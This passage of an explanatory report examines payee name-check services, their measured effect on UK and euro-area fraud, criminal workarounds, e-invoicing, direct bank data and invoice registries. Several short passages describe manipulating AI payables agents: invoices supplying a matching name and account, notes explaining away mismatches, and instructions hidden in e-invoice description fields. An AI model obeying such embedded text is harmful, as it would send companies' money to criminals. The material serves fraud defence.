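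In 2019, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce this service, Confirmation of Payee. The regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that more than 320 organisations now offer it. They cover over 99% of Faster Payments, the UK's main system for quick bank transfers, and complete more than two million checks a day. The euro area has required a similar service, Verification of Payee, since 9 October 2025.

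If the agent submits the packaging supplier's name with the criminal's account number, the check should return "no match". But the criminal also controls the name on the invoice. *Verification of Payee* (Cazenave and Hollette) includes a warning from the anti-fraud coordinator Chrystel-Anne Pomel that criminals have started telling companies the check works better for individuals and suggesting they transfer the money to the supplier's finance chief by name. An agent that copies both the name and the account number from such a request may get a perfect match, so it should take the name from the supplier's record instead.

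Even then, a match doesn't show that the company owes the money. It also doesn't rule out that a criminal opened the account in the supplier's name or a very similar one.

### Have name checks reduced fraud?

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) analysed payments from six banking groups between mid-2019 and the end of 2020. Accidental payments to the wrong account fell, but scams that a name check could prevent kept rising, even as a share of all payments. The regulator thought these scams would have risen more without the check, but the pandemic made this hard to establish.

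Where the stolen money went is better evidence. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, scam payments into accounts at firms with the check fell, while payments into accounts at other firms rose. Firms outside the scheme received a larger number of these scams than the six largest banking groups, although the six were much bigger. Criminals evidently preferred accounts that the check didn't cover.

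This makes it hard to measure the benefit by comparing the two groups. *Response to PSR Confirmation of Payee requirements for further participation*, from the British consumer group Which?, says the check reduced the value of scams by 10% relative to firms without it. Suppose each group had received £100 million from scams, and the check only moved £5 million from one to the other. Accounts with the check would receive £95 million and the rest £105 million, a gap of nearly 10%, although victims had lost just as much as before. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) reported only "some evidence" that the check had curbed the growth of some scams.

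Nearly every UK firm now offers the check, so criminals have fewer firms without it to move to. According to UK Finance, losses from scams that divert a payment from its intended recipient fell by about 37% between 2020 and 2025. Among these, businesses' losses to invoice and mandate scams fell from £43.6 million to £28.0 million. Losses from scams in which victims pay the person they meant to pay, such as a dishonest seller, more than doubled to £437 million. A name check can stop only the first kind of scam, so this pattern is what one would expect if the check worked and criminals adapted.

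The pattern isn't proof, because banks introduced other measures over the same years, and UK Finance says only that name checks and warnings "may help". A rule from October 2024 that makes banks refund many victims could also explain it. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that losses through Faster Payments fell by around 21% after the rule took effect. But the rule covers only individuals, charities and very small businesses, so it doesn't directly explain the fall in larger companies' losses.

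It is too early to judge the euro-area service. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) covers a year in which the check existed for less than three months. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports that 68% of people surveyed in Latvia had noticed the check. Half of those said it or an equivalent service had helped prevent incorrect transfers, but such transfers presumably include mistyped account numbers as well as fraud.

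### How criminals respond to a name check

Some criminals explain a mismatch before the victim sees it. The UK banks told the regulator that criminals often said the account was too new to produce a match. Other criminals had victims pay money mules whose names did match. According to the regulator's October 2021 response paper, also titled *Confirmation of Payee*, criminals even used a match to reassure the victim.

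An agent could do better than a person here, because code can hold every unmatched payment, however good the explanation. But if the company leaves the decision to the model, the criminal's explanation may work on it too. Jin and colleagues' tests included an attack that used a note to explain away mismatched bank accounts.

A shared list of suspicious accounts could catch some mule accounts that pass the name check. Banque de France (2026) expected such a list to start in France that May. It can't flag an account that nobody has reported yet, but a list like this might have caught the criminals who sent two victims' money to the same American account.

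Criminals can also avoid the Confirmation of Payee name check, which covers only UK transfers, by asking for payment to an account abroad. UK Finance reports that losses from scams involving international payments rose by 40% in 2025, to £69.6 million. Those losses include many kinds of scam, so this gap may explain only part of the rise.

### False mismatches and missing checks

Many legitimate payments fail a name check. The table compares the results Cazenave and Hollette report for France in December and January with Worldline's results for its own service.

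| Result | France | Worldline |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 66% | 52% |
| Close match | 13% | 38% |
| No match | 19% | 10% |
| No answer | 2% | Not given |

Worldline says its matching software was designed to find as many close matches as possible, which probably explains part of the difference. Mismatches often occur because a company trades under a different name from the one it registered. Cazenave and Hollette describe payers who copied a name from an official bank document and still didn't get a perfect match.

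If a company paid 10,000 invoices a month and 19% produced no match, staff would have 1,900 alerts on top of the 1,990 exceptions they already handle. The company could instead start by checking the 50 requests to change bank details. At the same rate, about nine of the 45 genuine requests would produce no match. If all five false requests also produced no match, more than a third of the alerts would involve false requests. The 19% rate is from France and comes mainly from consumers and single payments, so a company's own rate could be quite different.

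The rate should also fall as companies correct their records, because payers are shown the name on the account after a close match. Cazenave and Hollette have already seen close matches decline and exact matches increase. They recommend checking tax numbers instead of names, since these leave less room for interpretation.

For many companies, however, the name check doesn't happen. They send payments to the bank in large files, and most of Cazenave and Hollette's corporate clients had not yet adopted the check for these. Worldline reports that many companies opted out because their internal processes couldn't handle the extra step. If a payables agent adds its payments to such a file, the check doesn't protect them unless the company has turned it on.

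### Electronic invoices

With electronic invoicing, the supplier's accounting system sends the invoice to the buyer's system as labelled data instead of an emailed file. The data usually passes through service providers that have registered both companies, which helps keep strangers out. The amount and account number arrive in fixed fields, so the agent doesn't need OCR.

Some formats embed the data in a PDF so that people can read the invoice too. The company then has to check that the visible page matches the data, as with any split-view document. A description field can also contain an instruction aimed at the agent.

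A new bank account still needs a separate check, in case criminals have broken into the supplier's system. Suppliers also have to buy or connect suitable software, which is a bigger burden for a small firm. Italy has dealt with this by making electronic invoices compulsory for most domestic sales. Where they are optional, criminals can still send fake invoices to any company that accepts emailed PDFs.

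### Bank and payroll data from the source

A lender can similarly avoid the forged bank statement by asking the bank directly for the transactions, with the applicant's permission. A payroll company or tax authority can confirm income in the same way. The altered documents that fooled Ren and colleagues' loan reviewers would not matter to a lender with this data.

The lender, not the applicant, has to choose the connection, because a link to an "employer's payroll service" in the application is no more trustworthy than a phone number on an invoice. The lender also has to check that the account belongs to the applicant. Real transactions can still mislead. For example, a friend can send regular payments that look like a salary, and an applicant can leave out the account that shows large debts.

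Some people are paid in cash, have a bank that doesn't offer the service or don't want to share years of purchases. If the lender lets them upload statements instead, dishonest applicants will choose to upload too. Forgeries will then be more common among uploaded statements than among applications as a whole, so those files deserve more checks, although most senders may be honest.

For employee expenses, Accounting Today's article suggests connecting the expense system to company cards, electronic receipts and travel bookings. A claim for a $50 lunch then needs a matching card payment to a restaurant. This would stop most invented receipts, but it wouldn't catch a private meal on the company card, and cash purchases would still need a receipt.

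### Invoices pledged to several lenders

A registry can show that another lender already has a claim on an invoice, which even a genuine invoice doesn't show. If a business pledges the same $100,000 invoice to three lenders and the first records its claim, the other two can find that claim by searching the registry before paying, and keep the $80,000 each would have advanced.

American lenders file public notices of their claims on a business's assets. These notices often cover all of a business's invoices without identifying individual ones, so a lender can see only that someone else has a claim. Other registries record each invoice, sometimes as a code that lets lenders detect a duplicate invoice without revealing their customers to each other.

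The search finds nothing if the earlier lender doesn't use the registry, or if two lenders search before either has recorded a claim. An exact comparison can miss a duplicate if the borrower changes a detail on the second copy. An invented invoice that nobody has pledged before won't match any recorded claim. The lender can catch an invented invoice by asking the customer whether it owes the money, using contact details that didn't come from the borrower.

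### When the attacker knows which checks to expect

An adaptive attacker will look for a claim that the company doesn't test. The table shows how five ways of bypassing the checks affect a supplier payment.

| Situation | Checks that can fail | Checks that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal controls the supplier's mailbox | Sender's address, confirmation by email | Stored bank account, call to a number on file |
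| Employee helps the criminal | Any check that this employee performs | Order, delivery and callback records kept by other people |
| Supplier's record is already false | Stored bank account, call to a changed number | Bank name check, call to an older number |
| Criminal clones a voice | Any incoming call | Call that the company makes to a number on file |
| Purchase has no order | Three-way match | Confirmation from the employee who made the purchase |

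Extra checks help less when they depend on the same record. Checking the stored bank account and calling the supplier back both rely on the supplier's entry in the accounting system, so one false update can defeat both. The bank name check relies partly on another company's records, which a dishonest payables clerk can't edit.

The clerk can get around this check by adding a ghost vendor whose name matches the criminal's bank account. The stored account will match the invoice, the bank will confirm the name, and the criminal will answer the verification call. The company can still catch the fraud if the agent can't pay until a warehouse worker who doesn't report to the clerk has recorded that the goods arrived.
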